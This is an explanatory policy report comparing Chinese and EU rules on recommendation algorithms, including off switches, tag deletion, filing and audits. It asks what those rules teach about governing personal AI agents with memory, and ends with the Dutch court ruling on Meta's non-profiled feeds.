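# What rules on recommendation algorithms teach about governing personal AI agents

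## What does a personal AI agent with memory do that a recommender system does not?

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks the posts, videos, products or search results a person sees. Such systems produce TikTok's main feed and the similar products listed under an item in an online shop. China regulates them through provisions in force since 1 March 2022, and the European Union does so mainly through its Digital Services Act. Both require companies to let users switch personalization off and to explain how their systems work. China also requires companies to register certain algorithms with the state.

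A personal AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for one user, such as answering email, booking a table or filling a shopping basket, often through that user's accounts and other software. AI companies have been giving these agents memory, which is information about the user that an agent keeps from one conversation or task and uses in later ones. Fortune (2026) reported in January that all the leading AI labs were working on systems that have some understanding of a user's preferences and can handle tasks on their own. Lawmakers wrote the rules on recommender systems before such products reached the market. Whether those rules could also work for agents depends first on how similar the two technologies are in what they do with a person's data.

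### How a recommender gets from clicks to a ranking

A recommender starts from a log of the user's behaviour. *MPFormer* (2025), a paper on industrial-scale recommendation, describes a typical log. For each item a user has recently come across, it records the item's identity, the share of the video the user watched (from 0 to 1), whether the user liked, commented or shared, and codes for the author and subject tags. A shop logs purchases as well as clicks. The advertising system of Taobao, the Chinese shopping platform, uses up to 100,000 past interactions per user, according to *MUSE* (2025).

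A trained model then compresses the log into a list of numbers, and gives every item a list of the same length. The software estimates how well a user and an item match by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A larger sum means a positive response is more likely. The user's list serves as the profile, but its entries need not correspond to anything a person could name, such as "likes gardening". The Mozilla Foundation explains that TikTok also takes account of what similar users have watched, a practice known as collaborative filtering. The shop in *Clicks Versus Conversion* (2025) borrows a technique from language processing, treating each visit as a sentence and each product as a word, so that products which appear in similar visits count as similar.

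*E2E-GRec* (2025) describes the three stages that ranking usually takes. Candidate generation cuts billions of items down to a small subset. More computationally intensive models then score each item in that subset by the clicks or viewing time it is likely to bring. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the order for business aims such as diversity, fairness and monetization. The whole process must finish within a few hundred milliseconds.

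A recommender's score often combines several predictions. The Knight First Amendment Institute explains that, in the formula Twitter (now X) once published, the software estimates the probability of each kind of engagement, such as a like or a reply, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. If a like had a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply would score 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. It would rank above a post with a 25% chance of a like and no chance of a reply, which would score 0.25. The company decides what counts as success by choosing the weights. PPC Land reports that X's newer code, from January 2026, still ranks by predicted engagement, but a large neural network has replaced the hand-built features. TikTok likewise describes its score as an estimate of how likely a user is to interact with a video.

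All of this is profiling, which Article 4(4) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines, roughly, as automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Profiling also produces inferences, which are conclusions about a user that the user never stated, and it can do so without anyone intending it. *No Perfect Solution to Platform Profiling Under Digital Services Act* (Pershan and McCrosky, 2023) describes a hypothetical platform that knows only its users' hair length. The platform shows an advertisement to a few people at random, gets more clicks from those with short hair, and starts showing it mainly to them. The advertisement now goes mostly to men, although the platform holds no data on anyone's gender. Real logs contain far more than hair length, so the same thing can happen with ethnicity, religion or disability without anyone at the company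 noticing.

### How an agent remembers

The language model at the core of an agent works from the text in its context window. By itself, it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, and the window is far too small to hold everything from earlier sessions, as Du (2026) points out in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*. A memory system puts selected information from those sessions back into the window.

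In an invented example, Nora uses an agent that plans her meals and orders her groceries every week. It remembers that she has type 2 diabetes, which she mentioned once when asking about breakfast, and that she wants to spend no more than €90 a week. It also has her sister's address, because some deliveries go there.

*Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) describes the usual design. In the storage step, software splits past conversations into chunks, and a language model extracts the key facts from each one to save as database entries. When Nora writes "plan next week's dinners", the retrieval step finds the entries most similar to her request. The software adds them to the request, and the model answers from the combined text. The model therefore receives her diagnosis as an ordinary sentence, something like "Nora has type 2 diabetes". If she asks for a birthday dessert and the search misses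 that entry, the model answers as though she had never mentioned her diabetes.

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) calls this external memory because the information sits in a separate store. Internal memory instead embeds information about the user in the model itself, where a person would have much more trouble finding or deleting it. Researchers have studied external memory most for long-term use, and it is the kind that consumer assistants let their users see.

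ChatGPT's first memory feature, from 2024, saved a fact when a user gave it a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reviews many past chats and keeps an updated synthesis of them without the user having to ask, and in 2026 it rebuilt the memory system around that process. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a note that a user is going to Singapore in July, which the software later automatically rewrites to record that the trip took place.

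Summaries of this sort leave plenty of room for inference, and some designs explicitly require it. *ElasticMem* (2026) reproduces the instructions that several research systems give their models. One is to list all personal facts about the user, one per line. Another, from a system called MemoryBank, is to describe the user's personality traits and emotions, and to provide response strategies based on the model's own speculation. The recommender in the hair-length story inferred gender without anyone writing the word down, whereas an agent of this kind writes its guesses in sentences and consults them later. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, describes the contents of such a memory as "less what you said than what a system decided you meant".

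The last ingredient is data from connected accounts. A user's emails and photos can exceed a window of a million tokens (word fragments) by orders of magnitude, so Google's software searches them and adds the relevant pieces to the model's working text. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for restaurants near a hotel. The model looks for the trip in recent emails, then for past restaurant bookings that reveal the user's tastes. The paper also acknowledges that the model can make mistakes. It may conclude from a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user likes heavy metal, when the tickets were a present for a brother. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) describes a father whose hundreds of photos from a golf course could suggest that he loves golf, when he only goes there for his son. In Nora's case, the model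 could infer from a receipt for baby formula that an infant lives with her, when she bought the formula for her sister.

As of late 2026, the leading assistants have memory. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's Claude keeps a set of topics that it updates during a chat. It shares them with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. Claude's memory is on by default for personal plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Google's Gemini can use past chats and, if the user connects them, Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Microsoft 365 Copilot automatically saves key information from chats when its memory is on.

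### Five points of comparison

A recommender mostly holds traces of behaviour on one service, while an agent holds what people told it explicitly and whatever it can fetch from their mail and files. *When 'For You' Isn't for You* notes that TikTok's feed starts from implicit signals, such as how long a new user watches particular videos, whereas other networks start by having people choose whom to follow. A shop's recommender might register Nora's diabetes as a small change in some numbers, based on the products she lingers over. Her agent has the diagnosis in writing, along with data about her sister, who may never have used the agent. Claude does not store health information by default, but Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example of a reason to allow it, since the allergy matters when Claude suggests recipes for the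 week. This is much like Nora's situation, where the sensitive information is also what makes the agent useful.

A recommender starts when the user opens the app, without being asked. Assistants have mostly waited for a request, but this difference is shrinking. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) introduced a daily briefing that goes through mail and calendar in the background once a user has opted in. The same announcement presented Gemini Spark, an agent that accepts recurring tasks and keeps working after the user has closed the laptop. Nora's weekly order would work this way. She gave one instruction, and the agent has started every order since.

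A recommender suggests items and a person picks, so the person may only have to swipe past a bad suggestion. An agent can place a grocery order itself, and a bad order costs money and brings the wrong food to the door. Google says it designed Spark to ask before it spends money or sends an email, and Thurrott reported in August 2026 that online payments would always need human approval. Even with that check, Nora approves a finished basket. If her agent chose one yoghurt out of two hundred, it made a selection much like a recommender's, but she would see only that yoghurt unless she went looking for the other 199.

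**Users can read an agent's profile of them more easily than a recommender's.** A recommender's list of numbers would mean nothing to the person it describes, whereas an agent's memory is mostly text. Anthropic lets users open, correct and delete each topic, and Microsoft's Copilot displays a notice when it saves something. But what users can read may be incomplete. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's memory summary may leave out details, and that the sources shown under an answer may not include every factor that shaped it. Nora could read the agent's summary of her and still not learn why it switched her brand of bread.

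Companies present personal agents as working for the user alone, whereas recommenders serve both users and the business. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) names serving users and creating business value as the field's dual goals, and *MPFormer* requires its scoring function to include at least three business objectives, among them viewing time and the rate at which views turn into sales. The American grocery delivery company Instacart gives some reason for caution about whether agents are different. In June 2026 it was rolling out an assistant that fills a basket from a conversation, and PYMNTS's *Instacart Reports Agentic AI Assistant Drives Bigger Grocery Orders* (2026) highlighted the size of the orders. By August the company wanted to sell advertising inside those conversations, according to PYMNTS's *Instacart’s AI Assistant Turns Chitchat Into Cha-Ching* (2026). It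 launched an assistant named Clementine in September, as Moon (2026) reported in *Instacart now has its own AI assistant called Clementine*, and was testing ads there by early December, according to PYMNTS's *Instacart Tests Ads in AI Shopping Assistant Clementine* (2026). An advertising test does not prove that the assistant skews baskets, but a shopper with a €90 limit may want a smaller order than the company does, and advertisers now have a place in the conversation where she plans it.

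### Why a regulator might start from recommender rules

Platforms have had to comply with rules on recommendation algorithms for several years, while rules written for agents with memory have no such track record. Both technologies also use personal data to predict what someone wants and then narrow what that person gets to consider. In both, the company sees far more of the process than the user does and may have its own reasons for preferring one result. Much of what an agent does with memory also seems to fit the GDPR's definition of profiling. Working out from old receipts what Nora will want to eat next week is a prediction about her, though storing her sister's address hardly is.

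The main reason to doubt the comparison is that an off switch assumes the service still works without personalization. TikTok can still work, and its plan for EU users, which Pershan and McCrosky describe, was to fill the unpersonalized feed with videos popular where the user lives and around the world. Nora's agent could also plan meals without knowing her diagnosis and budget, but the food might be bad for her and cost more than she can spend. She gave it those facts so that it would use them. A rule that treats them like a viewing history could remove the part of the service she asked for. It also might not cover the mistake she has most reason to fear, which is that the agent spends her money based on a wrong inference.

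## What do Chinese and EU rules require of recommender systems?

China and the EU both require an off switch, a control that gives the user a version of the service not based on profiling or personal characteristics. Their other requirements differ a good deal, partly because the two sets of rules have different aims.

### Aims

China's provisions on recommendation algorithms (the Provisions) build on the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), a general law on personal data that has been in force since November 2021. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which issued the Provisions jointly with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator.

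Article 1 of the Provisions lists socialist core values, national security and the public interest as its first aims, followed by the rights of citizens and the healthy development of internet services (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022, in *Translation*). Article 6 requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and to spread "positive energy", a Chinese political term for upbeat content that suits the official line. Article 11 lists where such content should appear, including front pages, hot search terms and pop-up windows. Under Article 13, companies may carry news only from publishers within a range that the state sets. Article 14 forbids them to use algorithms to influence public opinion online or to evade supervision.

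One open purpose of the Provisions is thus to control public opinion, but they also contain many ordinary protections for consumers and workers. Article 14 also bans fake likes and rigged search rankings. Article 8 bans algorithms that lead users into addiction or overspending, and Article 20 protects the pay and rest of workers whose tasks an algorithm assigns.

Article 1 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), sets the goal of a well-functioning single market for online services, with a safe and trusted online environment that protects fundamental rights. User autonomy is the part of this goal most directly relevant to recommenders. Article 25 protects users' ability to make free and informed decisions. DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* calls the Act the first supranational regulation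 to address how far users can control recommender systems. It adds that such controls may conflict with platforms' economic incentives, which makes enforcement harder.

The EU's Digital Services Act also covers public debate, since Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess their effects on civic discourse and elections. These are platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users that the European Commission has designated as very large. During a serious threat to public security or public health, Article 36 lets the Commission order them to take countermeasures for up to three months. But the University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) explains that the Act works mostly through procedures and risk management. The Act does not regulate content as such, and none of its articles prescribes the values that a front page should display.

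This difference in aims affects what users can achieve by turning off personalization. A Chinese user who does so gets a feed that no longer depends on her own characteristics, but Articles 6 and 11 still govern what the company puts into it. An EU user who does so still gets a ranking the company chooses, within the limits of the law on illegal content.

### China's duties

Article 2 of the Provisions applies to anyone in mainland China who uses algorithmic recommendation to provide information services over the internet. It lists five kinds of algorithm: those that generate or synthesize content, push personalized content, rank and select, filter search results, or dispatch work and make decisions. The rules therefore cover much more than video feeds. China Justice Observer's *China Strengthens Regulation of Algorithm Recommendation Services from TikTok and Other Providers* (2022) also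 cites Meituan, whose platform schedules gig workers, and Ctrip, which shows travellers prices for flights and hotels. Article 2 sets no minimum number of users, so a new app has the same basic duties as a large platform.

Article 16 requires companies that use algorithmic recommendation to notify users clearly and to publish its basic principles, purposes and main operating mechanisms "in a suitable manner". Companies do not have to rank the factors by importance or explain why a particular user saw a particular video, so a general description of how the feed works could be enough.

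Article 17 requires companies to offer either an option that does not target the user's individual characteristics or a convenient way to switch off the recommendation service. If a user switches it off, the company must stop providing it at once. A video app could therefore replace the personal feed with one that is the same for everybody, or it could let users remove the feed, leaving them with search and the accounts they follow. Both would seem to comply, but only the shared feed preserves something like the original service.

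Article 17 also requires companies to let users choose or delete the user tags used to personalize recommendations. A user tag is a label that a company attaches to a person, such as "camping" or "new parent". Article 10 forbids companies from turning keywords for illegal or harmful information into interests or tags. An earlier draft also barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the final version dropped that language, according to Webster's summary of the changes.

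The last part of Article 17 requires companies that use algorithms with a major influence on users' rights and interests to give an explanation and bear liability according to law. A refused loan would plausibly qualify, but the order of videos in a feed would usually be too trivial.

Under Article 21, a company that sells to consumers may not use their preferences or buying habits to set unreasonably different prices or other terms. The concern is what Chinese consumers call "big data swindling", which the scholar Shazeda Ahmed describes as "a mix of dark patterns and dynamic pricing" that exploits differences in what people are willing to pay (cited in DigiChina, 2021). A travel site would fit this description well if it charged a loyal customer more than a newcomer for the same room on the same night because its software had learned that she rarely compared prices. A discount for first-time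 customers is harder to classify, since neither the Provisions nor PIPL defines "unreasonable". Violations are also difficult to prove. DigiChina points out that public accusations against ride-hailing and travel platforms rested on consumers' inferences from using them, and that nobody had identified code written for the purpose.

Article 24 creates a filing duty for services "with public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities", a phrase that the Provisions leave undefined. Within ten working days of launch, the provider must submit its name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it intends to make public. It must report any later change to this information within ten working days. Under Article 25, the CAC or its local office then has 30 working days to issue a filing number if the documents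 are complete. Because the article requires only that the documents be complete, a number does not by itself mean that an official has judged the algorithm safe or fair. The provider must display the number and link to the published part of its filing.

Services subject to the filing requirement must also undergo a security assessment under Article 27. Article 28 requires every provider to keep network logs and to give inspectors technical help and data.

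PIPL gives several of these duties a stronger legal basis, because national legislation ranks above agency rules. China Justice Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of China* (2021) reproduces the official translation, in which Article 24 requires transparency in automated decision-making and bans unreasonable price differences. A company that uses automated decision-making to push information or marketing to people must also offer an option not specific to their personal characteristics, or a convenient way to refuse. According to DigiChina, the word "convenient" appeared only in the final text. When an automated decision may significantly affect someone's rights, the person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by software alone.

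The law also gives people general rights to obtain a copy of their data (Article 45), have errors corrected (Article 46) and, on certain grounds, demand deletion (Article 47). If deletion is technically difficult, the company may only store and protect the data. This exception could matter for recommenders, because a trained model may retain traces of a person's behaviour after the original log has been deleted.

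China has since restated the off switch in the *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (English text from Sabio, 2024), which ranks between the law and the Provisions. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the regulation, and it took effect on 1 January 2025. According to China Justice Observer, it requires platforms to make the option easy to understand, find and use, and to let users refuse pushed information and delete their tags. An untargeted feed that users can reach only by going through five menus would probably not meet that standard.

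**Penalties.** The fines in the Provisions are tiny for a large company. Under Article 31, the authorities first respond to breaches of Articles 16, 17 or 24, among others, with a warning or public criticism and an order to fix the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they suspend its information updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about €12,000). The suspension would probably hurt far more, because a news or video app that cannot add new material soon has little to offer. Article 32 covers unreasonable price differences, but it sets no fine of its own and refers the authorities to other laws.

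PIPL's fines are much larger than those in the Provisions. A company that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases, the fine can reach 50 million yuan (about €6 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover, and the authorities can also suspend the business or have its licence revoked. Individual managers can also face fines of up to 1 million yuan. Article 31 of the Provisions defers to laws that already set a penalty, so a company that provides no off switch could face the larger fine if the omission also violates Article 24 of PIPL. PIPL doesn't require companies to register algorithms, so a company that only failed to file would normally face the smaller fines under the Provisions.

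### The EU's duties

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) covers fewer kinds of service. Its rules on recommenders apply to online platforms, which are services that store information users provide and disseminate it to the public at their request. Social networks and marketplaces qualify. A shop that sells only its own stock ordinarily would not, nor would a streaming service that shows only films it has licensed, even if they personalize heavily. The DSA defines recommender systems broadly. The definition, which Verfassungsblog's *Action Recommended* (2023) quotes in full, includes partly automated systems and the ordering of search results.

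Articles 25 and 27 apply to online platforms other than micro and small enterprises, roughly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Articles 34, 35, 37 and 38 apply only to very large platforms, for which the threshold is 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU's population.

Article 25 forbids platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise seriously impair their ability to decide freely. The article lists three of these "dark patterns" on which the Commission may issue guidelines: giving one choice more prominence, asking again after the user has already chosen, and making it harder to leave a service than to join. A platform that asked users every morning whether they wanted their personalized feed back would probably fall under the second. However, the ban does not apply to practices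 already covered by the GDPR or by the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices. Those laws cover many dark patterns, including misleading requests for consent to use personal data, so Article 25 may apply to fewer cases than its wording suggests.

Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Users should be able to find out, for example, that a feed depends mainly on viewing time and only slightly on likes. Article 16 of the Provisions does not clearly require that much detail. Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* notes that search engines are exempt and that platforms need not disclose every parameter. Verfassungsblog adds that terms of service are a poor place for the information,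 and that a statement such as "you liked similar content" explains very little.

Article 27 also requires platforms that offer several ways of ordering content to let users change their choice at any time, directly from the part of the interface where the ranking appears. It does not require platforms to offer more than one option.

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to provide, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that is not based on profiling. In the wording that Prighter's *Recommender systems* reproduces, the duty also covers search engines. A social network may use separate systems for its main feed, suggested accounts and search, and it would have to provide such an option for each.

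Under Article 38, a platform may replace profiling with any other method, such as sorting posts by date or overall popularity, and the results do not have to be good. Verfassungsblog criticizes the article for requiring, at a minimum, only a choice between profiling and no profiling, when ideally users could decide which data a recommender may use and where it comes from. For example, someone might be happy for a video app to learn from what she watches there but not want it to use her purchases elsewhere.

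The remaining duties concern harm to society and to groups of users. Under Article 34, very large platforms must assess their risks at least once a year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must cover the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public security, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. They must also consider how the design of their recommender systems contributes to each risk. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against the risks, which may include changing their recommender systems. Platforms choose the measures, at least initially, so two companies that find the same risk may respond differently.

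Article 37 also requires the platform to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors' fee may not depend on the result, and they may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. They give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the platform has one month to adopt a report that explains how it will carry out the auditors' recommendations or justifies why it will not. Article 40 lets regulators ask a very large platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms.

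**Rights under the GDPR.** The GDPR applies alongside the DSA, and the two rights below apply whatever the company's size. Article 15 gives people the right to access the personal data a company holds about them and to receive a copy. Article 17 lets them have that data erased on certain grounds, such as when the company no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent the company relied on.

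Article 21 of the GDPR, the right to object, comes closest to an off switch, but its effect depends on the company's legal basis for using the data. If the company profiles someone for direct marketing, it must stop when she objects. If it justifies a personalized feed by its own "legitimate interests", it must stop when she objects unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests. If it relies on her consent, she can withdraw that instead. But if it can show that it needs the profiling to perform a contract with her, she cannot object under Article 21. Article 22, the counterpart to PIPL's rule on significant decisions, restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, which an ordinary feed seldom has.

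**Penalties.** Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. National authorities called Digital Services Coordinators supervise most platforms. The Commission supervises the very large ones and has sole power to enforce the duties specific to them. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR and can fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for violating users' rights.

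A company with worldwide sales of €10 billion could be fined up to €600 million under the DSA and €400 million under the GDPR. The maximum under PIPL could be €500 million if the Chinese authorities counted all of those sales, but Article 66 does not specify whether they should. The maximum under the Provisions alone would be about €12,000. These limits do not show what fines regulators have imposed.

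The table sets the main duties side by side. "The CAC and partners" means the four agencies that issued the Provisions.

| Duty | Who must comply | What the user gets | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | | | |
| Notice and general explanation (Provisions, Art. 16) | Providers of any size | Notice that an algorithm is at work, and its basic principles, purposes and mechanisms | The CAC and partners |
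| Off switch (Provisions, Art. 17; PIPL, Art. 24) | Providers of any size | An untargeted option, or a convenient way to switch off or refuse | The CAC and partners; under PIPL, the CAC and other data protection departments |
| Deletion of user tags (Provisions, Art. 17) | Providers of any size | A function to choose or delete tags | The CAC and partners |
| No unreasonable price differences (Provisions, Art. 21; PIPL, Art. 24) | Sellers that use such algorithms, of any size | Protection from unfair terms based on personal characteristics | The CAC and partners; under PIPL, the CAC and other data protection departments |
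| Filing (Provisions, Art. 24) | Services able to shape opinion or mobilize people | A filing number and a link to the public part of the filing | The CAC and its local offices, with partners |
| **EU** | | | |
| No manipulative design (DSA, Art. 25) | Online platforms, except micro and small enterprises | An interface that does not deceive or manipulate | Digital Services Coordinators; the Commission for very large platforms |
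| Main parameters and accessible choice (DSA, Art. 27) | Online platforms, except micro and small enterprises | An explanation in the terms and conditions, and easy access to any options that exist | Digital Services Coordinators; the Commission for very large platforms |
| Off switch (DSA, Art. 38) | Very large platforms | At least one unprofiled option for each recommender | The Commission |
| Risk assessment and mitigation (DSA, Arts 34–35) | Very large platforms | Nothing to operate; indirect protection | The Commission |
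| Independent audit (DSA, Art. 37) | Very large platforms | Nothing to operate; an outside check on compliance | The Commission |
| Access, erasure and objection (GDPR, Arts 15, 17 and 21) | Organisations of any size that decide how and why to use personal data | A copy of the data, and conditional rights to have it erased or to stop its use | Data protection authorities |

### Differences that matter

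The difference in how the rules treat platform size is greatest for the off switch. A Chinese video app with 20,000 users must have one, while the DSA does not require one for a European video app with 20 million users, because the app is below the threshold in Article 38. The European app must still explain its main parameters, and its users can object under the GDPR. But an objection is a legal request whose outcome depends on the company's reasons for using the data, and most people would find a button easier. In practice, China may also treat small companies more gently. Article 23 of the Provisions provides for graded supervision based partly on the number of users, and Article 62 of PIPL allows special rules for small companies, although, as DigiChina observes, the law does not define "small".

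The most distinctive right China gives users is the right to delete tags. If a video app inferred from Nora's viewing that she was interested in diabetes, the Provisions would require the app to let her delete that tag and keep the rest of her personalized feed. The DSA has no equivalent. In the EU, she could switch the whole feed to a version that doesn't use profiling, if the app were large enough. She could also ask the company to erase the inference under the GDPR, but this would work only if one of the legal grounds for erasure applied.

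How much Nora gains from deleting the tag depends on the software. A recommender's numerical profile of her may have no entry for "diabetes", so the company could delete the visible tag while its model still predicts that she will watch videos about blood sugar. Article 17 refers to tags that the company uses for recommendations, but it does not expressly require the company to remove the same information from the profile or from the viewing history that produced it.

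China restricts personalized pricing more than the EU does. Chinese shoppers have a right to reasonably equal terms, though they may struggle to prove a violation. EU consumer law does not ban personalized pricing as such, but it requires online sellers to disclose when they have personalized a price through automated decision-making.

The EU has the more developed system of outside checks. China's Provisions require companies to examine their own algorithms regularly, and PIPL requires an impact assessment before automated decision-making as well as regular compliance audits. But neither has a general requirement, as the EU does, for an independent auditor to examine every year how very large platforms handle their risks. China instead requires companies, including some far below the EU's threshold, to give the state information near the launch of a service. The Chinese system would be more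 useful to a regulator that wanted to know which algorithms exist, while the EU's looks better on paper for finding out whether a platform has dealt with a risk to teenagers.

Article 17 of the Provisions and Article 38 of the DSA both require a non-personalized option, but neither makes it the default, so a company can comply while starting everyone on the personalized version. Data protection law sometimes requires a company to ask first. PIPL, for instance, requires separate consent for the use of sensitive information such as health data, and the GDPR also sets strict conditions for using it. But for an ordinary feed based on viewing time and likes, the non-personalized option protects only people who know it exists and take the trouble to use it.

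## Have platforms provided a working off switch?

Large platforms in China and the EU have provided off switches, but many work badly. Some are hard to find, some reset themselves, and some remove features that have little to do with personalization. The strongest evidence comes from a Dutch lawsuit against Meta, in which a judge went through the Facebook and Instagram apps screen by screen. The evidence from China is thinner and consists mainly of press reports, one commentator's test and a study of privacy policies.

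### China's switches

Several of China's largest apps had an off switch when the Provisions took effect on 1 March 2022. Pandaily's *Some Chinese Apps Allow Users to Easily Close “Personalize Recommendations”* lists the video app Douyin, the news app Toutiao, the messaging app WeChat, the shopping platform Taobao, the search engine Baidu, the restaurant review site Dianping, and the social networks Weibo and Xiaohongshu. TechNode also reported the rollout, adding that some apps, including WeChat, now listed the personal information they collected and where they shared it.

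Both reports drew on the Chinese newspaper *Economic Daily*. According to Pandaily, the newspaper wrote that users could turn off personalized recommendations with one click. Pandaily also noted that most apps buried the control deep in their settings menus.

Xiong Jie, a Chinese IT professional, reports that he needed a fair amount of time to find the off switches in several major apps, even though he knew what he was looking for. His article, dated 2 March 2022, appeared in English as CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*. He thinks companies want the switches to be hard to find, since a function that most users cannot find might as well not exist. He proposes requiring apps to ask for express permission before they personalize anything.

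Xiong tried the switches in Taobao and in Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, but describes the results only for Zhihu. The personalized recommendations stopped, but by his rough count the app's "Select" page then showed at most three new items a day. Answers from many days earlier kept reappearing, and several times the first page contained duplicates. Nothing from Zhihu's "Hot List", its most visited content, ever appeared on the "Select" page.

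Xiong suspects that Zhihu kept the feed sparse to get users to turn personalization back on. The absence of the Hot List supports him, because Zhihu could have shown popular questions to everyone without knowing anything about them. But this is one person's count on one app in the first days of a new rule, and Zhihu may not have built a proper replacement yet. Either way, the sparse feed seems to comply with Article 17 of the Provisions, which sets no standard for what remains after a user switches personalization off.

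Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2024) covered more companies in *Understanding Chinese Internet Users’ Perceptions of, and Online Platforms’ Compliance with, the PIPL*, but did not test their off switches. They compared the privacy policies of 13 popular platforms from before and after PIPL took effect in November 2021. The platforms came from the most widely used kinds of service, such as messaging, video, payment and shopping, and included WeChat, Douyin, Taobao, Weibo and Alipay. The researchers, two of whom were legal specialists, rated each newer policy on 15 topics as compliant, partly compliant or silent.

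Nine of the 13 platforms had changed their policies in response to the law, generally using clearer language and giving users more rights. Only WeChat, Douyin, Kuaishou and Taobao had changed their text on automated decision-making, the topic closest to the off switch. Alipay's policy did not mention this topic, and the other 12 only partly met the law's requirements on it.

PIPL requires that users have a convenient way to withdraw consent to the use of their data. The study also found that three platforms offered no way to do this and four required more than five steps, including Alipay, which required eight. Users who want to switch off personalization, which is a separate choice, face much the same obstacle.

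These results are about policy documents, which may describe a good switch badly or be well written even though the switch does nothing. Zhou and colleagues also rated the first policy each platform published after PIPL, so some policies may be older than the switches of March 2022.

In the second part of the study, the researchers interviewed 30 Chinese internet users and showed them passages from the policies of apps they often used. All the passages fell short of the law. The participants could recognize excessive data collection but had trouble spotting violations of the rules on separate consent. If this is typical, regulators cannot rely on users' complaints to identify apps with defective controls.

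China's industry ministry, one of the four agencies behind the Provisions, has testing bodies inspect apps without waiting for complaints. It then publishes lists of the apps that infringe users' rights, with the problem found in each. By July 2026 it had published 57 batches. One offence, set out in a 2020 ministry notice, is forcing users to accept targeted content. An app does this if it uses people's searches, browsing history or habits for targeting without clear notice and consent, and without an option to turn the targeting off.

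The lists also cover many other offences, such as collecting personal data without permission, so the number of batches is weak evidence about off switches. It is unclear how often the ministry has cited forced targeting. That offence also seems to apply only to apps with no off switch, so an app that hides its switch might never be listed for it.

### The complaint against Meta

Facebook and Instagram had let users switch to a chronological feed since March 2022, well before the DSA required an option without profiling. The dispute in the EU was mostly about how hard that feed was to reach and how long it stayed on.

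In April 2025, four organisations complained about Meta to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, on behalf of an Irish user of both apps. The regulator supervises Meta under the DSA because the company's EU subsidiary is in Dublin. The organisations were the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the European network EDRi, the German civil liberties group GFF and the design researchers Convocation.

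Bits of Freedom, Convocation Research + Design, EDRi and GFF's *Complaint against Meta Platforms* compares Meta's interfaces at three points between February 2024 and March 2025. Facebook users needed four steps to reach the chronological feed on a phone and three on a computer, while the profiled feed appeared as soon as they opened the service. To reach the chronological feed, they had to select a menu item labelled "Feeds", which hardly suggests a version without profiling. The only change the researchers noticed between July 2024 and March 2025 was that Meta had moved this item from the bottom of the menu to the top. Instagram's mobile app required only two steps.

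On both apps, a user who picked the chronological feed was back on the profiled feed after closing and reopening the app. The complaint contrasts this with LinkedIn, which kept the user's setting.

Article 27(3) of the DSA lets users select an option and change it at any time, but it does not expressly say that their choice must last. The complainants argue that a right to change a selection makes sense only if the selection otherwise stays in place. They also note that Article 25 lists repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice as a possible dark pattern. They consider Meta's conduct worse because it reversed the choice without asking.

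### The Dutch ruling

Bits of Freedom sent Meta formal demands on 1 August 2025 without waiting for the Irish regulator. After talks between the lawyers failed, it sued in Amsterdam in September. It chose summary proceedings, a fast procedure in which a judge can issue provisional orders, because the Netherlands was to hold a parliamentary election on 29 October. According to its summons, Facebook had about 9.9 million Dutch users and Instagram about 8.2 million (Bits of Freedom, 2025).

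The judge ruled on 2 October. CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* lists the findings for each screen. Instagram's home screen passed on iPhones and on the web, where users could switch directly from "For You" to "Following". It failed on Android, where the switch was hidden behind the Instagram logo. Reels, the short-video section, failed on every version.

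Facebook's home screen failed because users had to leave it and go through a menu to find a feed without profiling. Its comment sections passed because readers could change "Most relevant" to "Latest" on the spot. Facebook's Reels failed because it had no option without profiling, and the judge did not accept the search page as a substitute.

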